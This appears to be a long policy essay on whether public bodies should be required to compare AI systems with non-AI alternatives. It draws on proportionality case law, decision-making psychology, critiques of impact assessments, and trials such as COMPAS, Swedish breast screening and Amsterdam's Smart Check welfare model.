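The European Court of Human Rights still considers necessity when an employer or official makes an individual decision. In *López Ribalda v Spain* (2019), a supermarket had secretly filmed cashiers to find out who was stealing. The majority found no violation of the right to privacy. The dissenting judges, in the text published by the legal research service Lexploria, criticised the Spanish tribunal for calling the filming necessary without considering whether the employer could have used a less restrictive measure.

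### Whether the test can work

Scholars have argued for decades about whether a usable necessity test exists between the strict version, which almost never invalidates a measure, and the loose version, which gives judges wide discretion.

Robert Alexy, the German legal philosopher whose *A Theory of Constitutional Rights* (1985) is the standard account of the method, defends the strict version. In his view, necessity is a matter of efficiency. If the state can achieve the same aim while intruding less on the right, nobody has a reason to prefer the more intrusive way, and a judge can say so without ranking any values. The puffed rice ban fits this account. If the alternative achieves the aim even slightly less well, the state must give up something to protect the right, and the judge decides how much at the balancing step.

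Alexy later expressed the balance as a formula. In its simplest form, a judge rates the interference with the right and the importance of the competing aim as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), and divides the first rating by the second. A result above one means that the right prevails. (The full formula also includes the general weight of each principle and the reliability of the evidence, treated as equal here.) In the exam hall, the result depends on the baseline. Suppose a judge rates face matching as a moderate interference. Compared with no checks, stopping impostors is of serious importance, so the result is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 and face matching is lawful. Compared with ID checks, the gain is three more impostors stopped in every hundred. A judge might call that gain light and still rate the extra intrusion as moderate, so the result is 2 ÷ 1 = 2 and the candidates win. Under the strict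 version, the alternative has no effect on the outcome unless the judge uses it as the baseline in this last step.

Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, also keeps the necessity step strict in *Proportionality* (2012). His court had already shown how to avoid this problem in *Beit Sourik Village Council v Government of Israel* (2004), when it reviewed the route of the barrier that Israel was building in the West Bank. Retired senior officers had proposed a different route, which the military considered less secure. The court accepted that assessment, so the military's route passed the necessity step. At the balancing step, the court compared the two routes and struck down parts of the military's, because the small gain in security did not justify the much greater harm to the villagers. A court taking the same approach to the exam hall would weigh 2,000 templates against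 three more impostors in every hundred.

David Bilchitz, a South African legal scholar, wants the comparison made earlier, in the necessity step. In *Necessity and Proportionality* (2014), he argues that the strict version makes this step nearly pointless, while a version that accepts any less intrusive option would defeat nearly every measure. In his middle course, a judge lists the feasible alternatives, excludes any that do not achieve the aim in a real and substantial way, compares how far the rest affect the right, and then decides whether one of them is preferable overall. This brings some balancing into the necessity step, which Bilchitz accepts because he thinks a meaningful comparison of alternatives can't avoid it. His procedure is the closest of the three to what an official must do in an alternative analysis.

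The main objection to the test is that it lets judges replace the government's choice with their own. *The Proportionality Test*, a Canadian law review article, quotes Patrick Monahan's complaint that some Charter rights are like "blank slates" on which judges can write what they please. On this view, a tolerance of five is a political decision that should be made by elected ministers, or by an examination board that knows its candidates.

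There are decent replies. A judge who finds that a measure fails does not usually have to impose the alternative, and the government can still choose any measure that passes. Barak describes this as a zone of proportionality within which lawmakers decide. A judge who must say what the alternative would lose, and why the loss is acceptable, also gives critics specific reasoning to challenge. The strict version still involves a political choice, but the organisation proposing the measure makes it when defining the aim, often without explaining it.

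Stavros Tsakyrakis rejects the method more broadly, arguing in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009) that it treats moral questions as questions of measurement, as though privacy and security could go on the same scale. He thinks a right is meant to rule out some reasons for action, whatever the gain. On this view, numbers such as Alexy's 1, 2 and 4 would make the problem worse by hiding a moral judgment behind arithmetic. Kai Möller answers in *Proportionality: Challenging the Critics* (2012) that balancing can mean moral reasoning about which interest should give way, with no common scale.

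Tsakyrakis's objection is strongest against the balancing step and weaker against the comparison of alternatives, much of which is factual. The board can find out how many impostors each method catches, how long it takes and what data it needs. His view of rights also does not excuse organisations from making the comparison. A system that no gain could justify would be unlawful even if it beat every alternative.

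Legal systems also differ in which step of the test usually decides a case. Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the German Constitutional Court, found in *Proportionality in Canadian and German Constitutional Jurisprudence* (2007) that Canadian judges usually decided cases at the necessity step, while German judges relied more on the final balance. He suggested that Canadian judges did some of their balancing at the necessity step. A ruling that a measure was "not necessary" may therefore mean different things in the two countries, and an official should be careful about using a phrase from one as a rule in the other.

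### Who has to prove it

In principle, the burden falls on whoever limits the right. The commentary *Section 1* explains that the government must satisfy every part of the *Oakes* test. Barak takes the same view. EU law also puts the burden on the organisation or authority that uses the data, and the police rulings since 2023 make this explicit.

In practice the burden is shared. A government cannot disprove every conceivable alternative, so judges tend to consider those that are obvious or that someone has raised. The challenge in *Schwarz* therefore failed for lack of a good alternative. In the Romanian case the association could point to a cheaper measure that it had tried. The Strasbourg judges went further in *Animal Defenders* and said that the state did not have to prove that it could not achieve its aim without the ban.

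The Czech police had internal rules for deciding how long to keep biometric data. MediaLaws reports that the CJEU would not let them rely on these rules to show compliance, because nobody outside the police could see them. The police had to show by other means that keeping the data was strictly necessary. An alternative analysis kept in a department's files might have the same problem unless the department is prepared to disclose it when someone challenges the system.

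The burden of proof is likely to matter more than the choice between the strict and tolerant versions of the test, because data comparing face matching with ID checks in exam halls rarely exists. A board that wants face matching may have the supplier's accuracy tests, but it has probably never measured how many impostors its own staff catch. If the board has to prove that ID checks are less effective, it loses until it runs a trial. If the candidate instead has to prove that ID checks are as effective, the candidate loses, since only the board could run a trial.

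## Why having to compare options might change a decision

Few AI systems come before a judge, so a duty to compare options must mostly influence decisions inside the organisation, where the people involved often already want the system. It prevents a harmful deployment only when a better non-AI alternative exists, the analysis finds it, and the finding changes the decision. Otherwise, the duty only takes up time on that project.

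### Multiplying the odds

Suppose that a better alternative exists for 30 of every 100 proposed systems, that the analysis finds it in half of those cases, and that decision-makers act on the finding four times in ten. (The figures are invented, and "finds" means finding something the organisation would otherwise have missed.) The duty then stops

0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.06,

or six harmful deployments per 100 projects. If decision-makers act on only one finding in twenty, the number falls to 0.75. Even a flawless search would then raise it only to 1.5, so a government in that position would gain more from giving someone the power to refuse than from writing a better form.

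The duty also delays or blocks systems that would have helped people. In this hypothetical example, the analysis wrongly favours an alternative in 5% of the 70 useful projects, decision-makers act on right and wrong findings equally often, and the paperwork delays every project by a month. Each system would otherwise run for five years and stop on a fixed date, and a year of a harmful system harms people as much as a year of a useful one helps them. The table shows the effects in years of operation per 100 projects.

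| Effect of the duty | Decision-makers act on 40% of findings | Decision-makers act on 5% of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided by stopping harmful systems | +30.0 | +3.8 |
| Harm avoided because the other harmful systems start late | +2.0 | +2.4 |
| Benefit lost by blocking useful systems | −7.0 | −0.9 |
| Benefit lost because the other useful systems start late | −5.7 | −5.8 |
| Net effect | +19.3 | −0.5 |

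When decision-makers mostly ignore the analysis, requiring it does slightly more harm than good, because the harm from delay is about the same whether or not anyone reads the result. On these figures, the benefits equal the harms when decision-makers act on about 6% of findings. Counting staff time would raise that threshold.

The sum leaves out some benefits. A team might keep the system but narrow it, as the EU court told the Romanian flat owners to consider with their cameras. A team might also drop a weak proposal to avoid writing the justification, and nobody outside would learn of it.

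### Thinking of another option

People seldom look for options they haven't been given. In a 1993 experiment by Legrenzi, Girotto and Johnson-Laird, participants could ask questions before deciding whether to do something, such as see a film in a foreign city. They asked almost entirely about the film and hardly ever about what else they could do there.

Paul Nutt, an American management researcher, found a similar habit in organisations. In a 1993 study he reconstructed 168 decisions, and Chip and Dan Heath report the results in *Decisive* (2013). Only 29% of the teams had considered more than one alternative. Decisions about whether to do a single thing failed 52% of the time in the long run, compared with 32% for decisions between two or more options. A council that asks "Should we buy the repair tool?" is making the first kind of decision. However, Nutt observed these organisations and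 did not assign them to a method. A team with time to work up a second option may be better run in other ways, and a team in a crisis may have only one option and poor odds anyway.

Experiments on shoppers deal with that problem by assigning people at random. The opportunity cost of a purchase is what the buyer gives up by spending the money, and Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009), in *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, tested whether buyers think of it unprompted. They asked 150 students to imagine finding a film they wanted on sale for $14.99. Some chose between buying it and not buying it. For the others, the second option read "Keep the $14.99 for other purchases", which means the same thing. The share who would buy fell from 75% to 55%. The effect also appeared with real money, when 88 students chose between a $10 mug and a $3.99 one. The cheaper mug was chosen by 40% of those who saw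 no note and 60% of those who saw a note pointing out that it left them $6.01 to spend on something else.

Two of the other experiments come closer to what officials do in an alternative analysis. In one, 235 students chose between a $700 stereo and a $1,000 stereo, and some of them first wrote down every advantage and disadvantage they could think of. Writing the list made no detectable difference to their choices. A note that the cheaper stereo left $300 in cash raised the share choosing it from 66% to 87% among students who wrote no list, and from 70% to 86% among those who did. An ordinary impact assessment is much like that list, since a team can fill pages with a system's risks and benefits without thinking of anything outside the system.

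In the other experiment, 150 students chose between two phones that differed in price by $20. Some had first listed things they would like to buy for about $20, in what looked like an unrelated study. Of these, 47% chose the cheaper phone, compared with 30% of the rest. The students who made lists had thought of the alternatives themselves, as officials must when a rule requires them to name some.

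Later research has found a much smaller effect. *Opportunity cost neglect* (Maguire, Persson and Tinghög, 2023) pooled 39 experiments with 14,005 observations and found an average effect of 0.22 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small, compared with 0.45 to 0.85 in the original work. Without the original studies, the average was 0.16. A reminder with an effect of 0.16 would cut the share of film buyers from 75% to about 69%, rather than to 55%. Nearly all of the choices were also hypothetical.

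Of the three public policy studies that Maguire and colleagues included, one found no effect, one a moderate effect and one a large effect. Persson and Tinghög (2020) found the moderate effect in *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*. They tested 957 people, including members of the Swedish public and international experts on setting priorities in health care. Participants playing the role of policymakers were six to ten percentage points less likely to invest in a public health programme when the question included a reminder that the money could go elsewhere.

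Professional decision-makers may therefore overlook alternatives too, and a short prompt can help, though probably only a little. These experiments also measure whether people spend less, not whether they choose better. The alternatives in them were other goods to buy with the same money, whereas an alternative analysis looks for another way to do the same job. For example, telling an official that the AI budget could pay for a playground does not prompt them to consider whether an extra question on the repair form could do the AI system's job.

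### Giving the other option a fair hearing

A team can write down an alternative and still dismiss it unfairly. People who have spent months on a proposal are at particular risk of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what they already think. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tried to correct this bias in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They prompted some participants to consider the opposite possibility, through either instructions or materials that made it more noticeable, and told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite reduced the bias more.

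This matters for how governments word their rules. A rule that says "Assess the system objectively" resembles the weaker instruction. Few rules go as far as the stronger one, which would be closer to "Set out the best case for hiring a clerk instead."

The technique has also worked on experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) studied anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. Experts who listed arguments against the number gave estimates that were less influenced by it. For a public body, a supplier's headline accuracy figure could easily be the anchor.

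*Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023) was a more rigorous test, with disappointing results. It registered its methods before collecting any data, to guard against dropping unwelcome findings. It compared considering the opposite, teaching people about bias, and telling them about social norms. Only the message about norms reduced people's tendency to choose information they already agreed with. None of the three significantly reduced the tendency to judge such information more favorably, one of the biases that Lord and colleagues had corrected. The 2023 study concerned ideological conflict, and a manager's attachment to a pilot project may be easier to loosen than a political conviction, but a sentence on a form is still a weak remedy for a stubborn bias.

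Training may have a stronger effect than a requirement to compare options. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* reports a test of 290 graduate students, who received one training session on confirmation bias either before or after working through an unannounced business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Those trained first were 19% less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the starting hypothesis. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) also found a benefit among working professionals, in an experiment that included most of one European country's national risk analysts. Both results are encouraging for a government willing to train its project teams, but none of the rules on alternatives would have that effect just by adding a box to a form.

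Having to explain a decision to someone else might also make people more careful. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People need to know that they will have to justify themselves before they form an opinion, because those who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending their choice. They also should not know what their audience thinks, because people who do tend to drift towards its views. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason for asking, and care more about accuracy and how people reached the judgment than about the outcome.

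The existing rules only partly meet these conditions. Canadian departments answer the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, which is early enough, but a Level III system goes to the department's deputy head, whose enthusiasm for automation the staff probably know about. British officials can't know the views of everyone who might read a transparency record, but the record usually describes a tool that the body has already chosen. New Zealand asks why the algorithm is "a better alternative", so agencies can tell which answer is expected. Australia's assessment fits the research best because officials describe the problem before proposing a solution, although the assessment stays inside the agency.

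### A classroom trial of the forms

In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), Nari Johnson and Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University studied what happens when people fill in real AI assessment forms. They put 38 students into teams of three or four and gave each student the role of machine learning scientist, product manager or user representative. Each team completed one of three forms, from the Canadian Treasury Board, the US government's Chief Information Officers Council or Microsoft. The product was a hypothetical, realistic video chatbot, which half the teams assessed for general use and half for screening job candidates. The class had 80 minutes, and the students answered the same questions before and after the exercise.

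Students' average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a scale that ended at 5, and their excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. Half the students changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was the most urgent for their product. The wording of the form visibly influenced their concerns. Five students who used Microsoft's form, which asked about stereotyping, newly listed it among their top concerns, and none who used the other forms did. Several who used the American form, the only one with a question about children, began to worry about them.

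This suggests that a question about non-AI alternatives would at least make a team think of some, and that leaving the question out would have a downside. But the study had no comparison group that discussed the product for the same 80 minutes without a form. The sample was small, and the researchers ran no significance tests. They measured opinions and did not ask the students whether the company should go ahead, so the results provide little evidence about the last step of the chain, where a finding changes a decision.

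Some of the students' complaints apply to that step. Several didn't know enough about an imagined product to answer the questions, the usual difficulty with early assessment. One who used the Canadian form noticed that an organisation could answer yes to many of the questions about safeguards if it had an in-house procedure, whatever that procedure contained. It could therefore satisfy them without becoming any safer.

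### How a duty turns into paperwork

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, spent much of her career studying the gap between having a procedure and achieving its purpose. In *Working Law* (2016) she examined how employers responded to laws against discrimination. According to Selbst's summary in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), a vague law lets firms decide for themselves what compliance means. They set up offices, appoint diversity officers and run training. Managers start talking about litigation risk and the business value of diversity instead of injustice. Eventually judges treat the offices and training as evidence that the firm has obeyed the law, even where the workplace is no more equal. Scholars call this symbolic compliance. Ari Waldman, a law professor, found a similar pattern in privacy law, where procedures meant to protect people lost their substance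 once firms put them into practice.

A requirement to "consider alternatives" is vague enough for the same thing to happen. A council's digital team might design a template with a box for alternatives, and staff would soon learn that writing "manual processing: too slow" gets a project approved. Auditors would count the completed boxes. If a tenant sued, the council would produce the form, and a court that gives weight to careful examination, as the Strasbourg judges did when they ruled on political advertising, might accept it. All this could happen without anyone being dishonest. The Canadian scoring makes it easier, since it gives no credit for a real comparison.

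Jacob Metcalf, who studies the governance of algorithms, and his co-authors (2021) argue that what counts as an adequate assessment, and when it takes place, depends on struggles between parties with unequal power. The people best placed to say that an analysis is inadequate, such as tenants or benefit claimants, usually have the least say in whether it passes.

Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, applies this theory to AI assessments and separates two aims, making developers consider harms early and creating a record from which regulators and the public can learn. He expects firms' interest in profit and in avoiding liability to frustrate the first aim, except in organisations that feel a social obligation beyond compliance. The record can still be useful when compliance is patchy, because regulators learn more from many imperfect assessments than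 from none. Selbst was writing about private firms and says that public bodies need a separate discussion, although he notes that agencies also bend policies to suit their main mission. This limits how far his conclusions apply to duties to compare alternatives, most of which bind governments. His defence of record-keeping also depends on others seeing the record, so it supports rules that require publication more than rules that only require the assessment to be kept on file.

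Managers' priorities can sometimes support the law's purpose. Selbst cites research by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who argued that companies take privacy more seriously when they treat it as an ordinary business risk. Similarly, managers could take an alternative analysis more seriously when the non-AI option is cheaper, because they already want to save money. They would need no moral argument for the council's extra question if it costs almost nothing. That incentive is missing when the alternative is kinder but more expensive, such as hiring a clerk, so box-ticking is most likely where the better option is to spend more on staff.

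A duty to compare options can also change a decision when nobody takes the comparison seriously. Under American environmental law, some projects need a long and expensive impact statement and others only a short assessment. According to Selbst, Bradley Karkkainen argued that the cost of the long version pushes developers towards practices that qualify for the short one. By the same reasoning, a council that adds a question to its form instead of using AI avoids the AI paperwork altogether. But this pressure discourages useful AI systems as well as harmful ones.

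Consulting the public does not necessarily fix a weak analysis. In participatory design, people who will use a technology, or live with its effects, help to design it. Gautam (2024), in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, argues that helping to design an AI system, even critically, reinforces the belief that AI is necessary. Participants discuss how the system should work, but never whether to have one. He cites a 2023 review by Delgado and colleagues of 80 participatory AI projects, of which only ten involved people in setting the AI's scope and purpose and only three involved them throughout. He also describes a Danish health records system that required clinicians to record patient data in a new way, although their existing method met their needs.

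Gautam proposes that participants also work on non-AI solutions. He expects this to show where AI is really needed, and not necessarily to end in refusal. The review's figures show that participants rarely get to ask whether a project needs AI, but not that the other 70 projects would have ended differently if participants had been able to ask. Gautam does not test his proposal.

### When the present process is the problem

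Defenders of AI have a serious objection to this requirement. Nobody had to write an assessment before the council adopted first come, first served. If the council must show that the AI tool beats every alternative but never has to justify the queue, tenants without heating suffer for its caution. The same applies where officials now make the decisions slowly, or with biases that nobody has measured. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues more generally in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a rule guarding only against the risks of acting overlooks the risks of leaving things as they are.

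Psychological research gives the objection some support. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser showed that people choose an option more often when a question presents it as the existing arrangement. An untried alternative can also have an unfair advantage, since nobody has seen it go wrong. Maguire and colleagues cite Weiss and Kivetz's argument that people choosing under outside constraints may exaggerate the benefits of options that are not in front of them.

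A proper alternative analysis also examines the present process, perhaps for the first time. A council that counts how many urgent repairs wait more than a day will find out how bad its queue is, and this evidence may be the strongest argument for the AI tool. It may also support adding the extra question to the form, which the council would never have considered if it had compared only the tool and the queue. Selbst observed in 2021 that nobody could yet predict in detail whether a particular AI system would be more or less biased than people. That uncertainty is a reason to measure both rather than choose either by default.

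How well this reply works depends on the rule. It works well for a duty to record or justify a choice, because the same questions can be asked about the old process and the new one. It works less well for a duty to refuse, because the examination board could be turned down for lack of a trial even if its staff are missing half the impostors. Regulators could reduce this problem by allowing a short, limited trial to collect the missing figures, though a trial also exposes people to the system before anyone has shown that it is needed.

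The objection is also stronger when fewer projects have a better alternative. If the share is 5% instead of 30%, decision-makers act on 40% of findings, and the other figures in the earlier calculation stay the same, the duty stops only one harmful system per 100 projects and blocks nearly two useful ones. Its net effect changes from a gain of about 19 years of operation to a loss of about 12. It breaks even at a share of about 15%. A government could improve the result by requiring the full comparison only for kinds of use where simpler methods often do as well as AI, but it would need trials to identify them.

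## Trials that compare AI with people and simpler methods

With the invented figures used earlier, a requirement to compare options would break even if about 15 in every 100 proposed systems had a better non-AI alternative. Nobody has measured the real share, and counting published trials would not reveal it, because researchers choose which systems to test and often pick controversial ones. The trials do show which kinds of work a simple method tends to do as well as AI.

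### Predicting what people will do

COMPAS is commercial software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared its predictions for 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, with those of 400 members of the public recruited online. Each person read short descriptions of 50 defendants and guessed whether each would reoffend within two years, so every defendant received 20 guesses. According to *Court software may be no more accurate than web survey takers* (2018), a release from Dartmouth College, the pooled guesses were right for 67% of defendants and COMPAS for 65.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The descriptions contained seven facts about each defendant, while COMPAS uses 137.

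Dressel and Farid also tried a formula that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions, and it did nearly as well as COMPAS. This result matters more for an alternative analysis because a court could easily apply a two-line formula but can't ask 20 strangers about every defendant.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made people look better at predicting than they would be in practice. The descriptions listed only the most useful facts, participants learned after each guess whether they were right, and about half of the defendants reoffended. A judge reads long and messy files and may never hear what happened next. Lin and colleagues collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people, using four sets of records. Under the original conditions, the results were much the same as before, with people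 right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. On the other three sets, people did worse than the software. Only 11% of the Broward defendants were rearrested for a violent crime, and COMPAS predicted this correctly 89% of the time. People were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it, because they expected far more violence than there was.

However, predicting that no defendant would commit a violent crime would also have been right 89% of the time. Lin and colleagues therefore checked how well each method ranked people by risk. In one set of records, they measured what share of the actual reoffenders were in the half of offenders that each method rated riskiest. A random half would contain 50% of them. The half chosen by people who had read detailed descriptions contained 58%, the half chosen by an established risk tool 74%, and the half chosen by the researchers' own logistic regression,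 a standard statistical formula that adds up weighted factors, 80%.

A simple formula was thus a strong alternative to the software and unaided human judgment was a weak one, although the people tested were not judges. *Can Nonexperts Really Emulate Statistical Learning Methods*, a reply to Dressel and Farid, also found that statistical methods beat lay people in important ways that the original measures had missed. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a systematic review of research on predicting reoffending, found that logistic regression performed about as well as more complex models. A court that replaced COMPAS with a formula would save money and have a rule that defendants could check. The change would not remove every harm. Both the human guesses and the software produced significant racial disparities, and a formula based on past convictions would carry over any bias in past policing.

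The Fragile Families Challenge was a much larger test. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave researchers data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables on each, collected between a child's birth and age nine. They asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent losing a job. The teams saw the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers scored them on families whose outcomes they had not seen. The score was

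R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors) ÷ (the squared errors from predicting the average for everyone).

A score of 0 means the model is no better than predicting the average for every family, and 1 means it is perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At a score of 0.2, the typical error is only about a tenth smaller than when predicting the average. The organisers had also built a benchmark from four variables that an expert picked: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status, her education, and the same outcome or a similar measure at age nine. This benchmark was only slightly worse than the best entry and beat many of the others.

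Salganik and colleagues stress that their result covers six outcomes in one study. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* and concluded that the reasons their lives were hard to predict may apply widely. Newer methods and richer data may predict better. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, models that read essays by British people born in 1958 predicted their education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessment. That result comes from one generation, whose schooling may differ from that of today's pupils.

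Between 2012 and 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a dropout risk score for every pupil in grades six to nine, using more than 40 facts about each one, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton, Hardt and Abebe studied nearly a decade of the department's records and found that the scores ranked pupils accurately by risk. The scores may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the data were also consistent with no effect.

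Perdomo and colleagues then argued that the state could target help just as efficiently using only information about pupils' schools and districts. Dropouts are so concentrated in certain places that an official can learn most of what they need from knowing which school a pupil attends. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) cites the study as evidence that such systems can deliver much of their value without individual predictions. The non-AI alternative would be to send more counsellors to the schools with the most dropouts. The department also never told schools what to do with a high score and didn't systematically record what help pupils got, so it could not have found out whether a bad result was due to the scores or to how schools responded to them.

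Early warning can still be worth having. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that it reduces chronic absence and course failure, from a trial by Faria and colleagues (2017) that randomly assigned 73 American high schools. After a year, 10% of pupils in the schools with early warning were chronically absent, compared with 14% in the others, and 21% had failed a course, compared with 26%. But the schools flagged pupils using simple thresholds, such as too many missed days or a failed course, rather than machine learning. A more complex model might spot patterns that school leaders miss, or help small districts by learning from larger ones' data, but a district would need to test it against the thresholds to find out.

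### Where AI did better

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, found a large advantage for AI over judges in deciding who should wait in jail for trial. The researchers trained a model on several hundred thousand New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. In their simulations, releasing people by predicted risk could cut missed court appearances by up to 25% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 42% with no increase in missed appearances.

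Any such comparison is difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, and judges may have seen something in the courtroom that isn't in the records. Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that defendants were assigned to judges roughly at random and that some judges were much more lenient than others. They started with the defendants a lenient group of judges had released, because all of their outcomes were known. They then had the model choose which of these defendants to jail until it was as strict as a harsher group of judges. The model's extra jailings prevented more failures than the harsher judges' did.

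This was a simulation, and real judges may not follow a score. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that after Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score, releases before trial rose only a little, and judges drifted back towards their old habits. The simulation also showed only that the model did better than judges, not that it did better than a simple rule. *Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (2020), by Jung and colleagues, found that a checklist using only a defendant's age and history of missed court dates did about as well on bail cases as a complex model.

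AI has also beaten an existing automated system. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2019) describes a University of Chicago model that predicts which police officers are at risk of incidents such as using unjustified force, so that supervisors can step in early. The model correctly identified 10 to 20% more of the officers who went on to have an incident within a year than the existing system did, with 50 to 60% fewer false alarms. Because both kinds of error fell, a different choice of threshold can't explain the improvement. The comparison did not test whether supervisors then prevented any incidents.

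The best recent comparison is a Swedish trial of breast screening, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Gommers and colleagues reported on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan so that low-risk ones went to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and it marked suspicious areas. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results from the trial showed that using AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

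Gommers and colleagues compared two complete ways of running a screening service and followed the women long enough to count the cancers that each had missed. This is very good evidence for a health service that is short of radiologists. The trial did not test other uses of the same money, such as screening women more often, so it would satisfy the current American requirement to compare AI with the existing process more fully than it would satisfy the 2024 wording on "alternative strategies".

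There is less evidence on language models in public services. In a 2024 test for Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, staff and Llama 2, a language model from 2023, each summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Reviewers who did not know that AI had written some of the summaries gave the human ones 81% of the available marks and the AI ones 47%. Today's models are far better, so the scores are out of date, but any department could repeat the test in a few days with its own documents.

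Larger trials have often lacked this sort of comparison. In 2025 the UK government reported that 20,000 officials who had used Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months thought it saved them 26 minutes a day. Asking people how much time they saved doesn't show what they did with that time or whether their work was as good. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own evaluation that year and found no evidence that time savings had raised productivity. In a small set of observed tasks, staff with Copilot analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately than staff without it.

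### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went further than most public bodies by testing an AI system and its own caseworkers for the same faults. When a resident applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and passes suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over this first screening. The city wanted the model to lead to fewer investigations, be right more often, avoid bias and outperform the caseworkers. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), officials expected it to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

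The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model scored the risk of each application using 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists two recommended assessments, a DPIA and a FRAIA. The FRAIA is a Dutch assessment that includes a step on necessity and less intrusive means. The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte were among those who approved the project.

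In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory group that included welfare recipients, called for the experiment to stop. It argued that using so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some of the variables the group had objected to and continued the experiment.

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from the previous year and had staff check the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city then tested its caseworkers in the same way, which organisations rarely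 do, and found a different bias, as they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Most of the model's bias by nationality disappeared after the team gave some past cases more weight than others in the training data. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

The pilot ran in spring and summer 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The model sent more people to investigators than the old process had, and the chance that an investigation was justified hardly changed. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch nationals more likely than others. That November Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official for social affairs, stopped the pilot because he couldn't be sure the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated the cost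 at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Lighthouse Reports offers a likely reason for the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare applicants. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model correctly flags 70% of faulty applications and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. Among 1,000 training cases, half of them faulty, it flags 350 correctly and 100 wrongly, so 78% of its flags are right. Among 1,000 real applications, 70 of them faulty, it flags 49 correctly and 186 wrongly, so only 21% of its flags are right, even though it distinguishes faulty from sound applications equally well. Raising the score needed for a flag would have reduced the number of investigations, but it would not have explained or fixed the new bias.

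Accounts of the pilot disagree about how effective the model was. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the model seemed to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, describes the model as no more effective than the caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports' account of its methods, the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. If so, the city could compare the pilot only with the caseworkers' results on earlier applicants, and neither verdict on effectiveness is firm. The accounts agree that the city could not show the model was free of discrimination.

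Amsterdam wrote its assessments before the pilot, and they led to changes in details of the model but did not stop the project. The project ended when officials tested the model on live cases and saw the errors. This favours requiring a measured trial rather than a form, although the test came late and was expensive. The Algorithm Register entry is a poor record of the episode, because it lists the system as out of use since September 2023 but still includes the claim that the model judges applications better than staff do.

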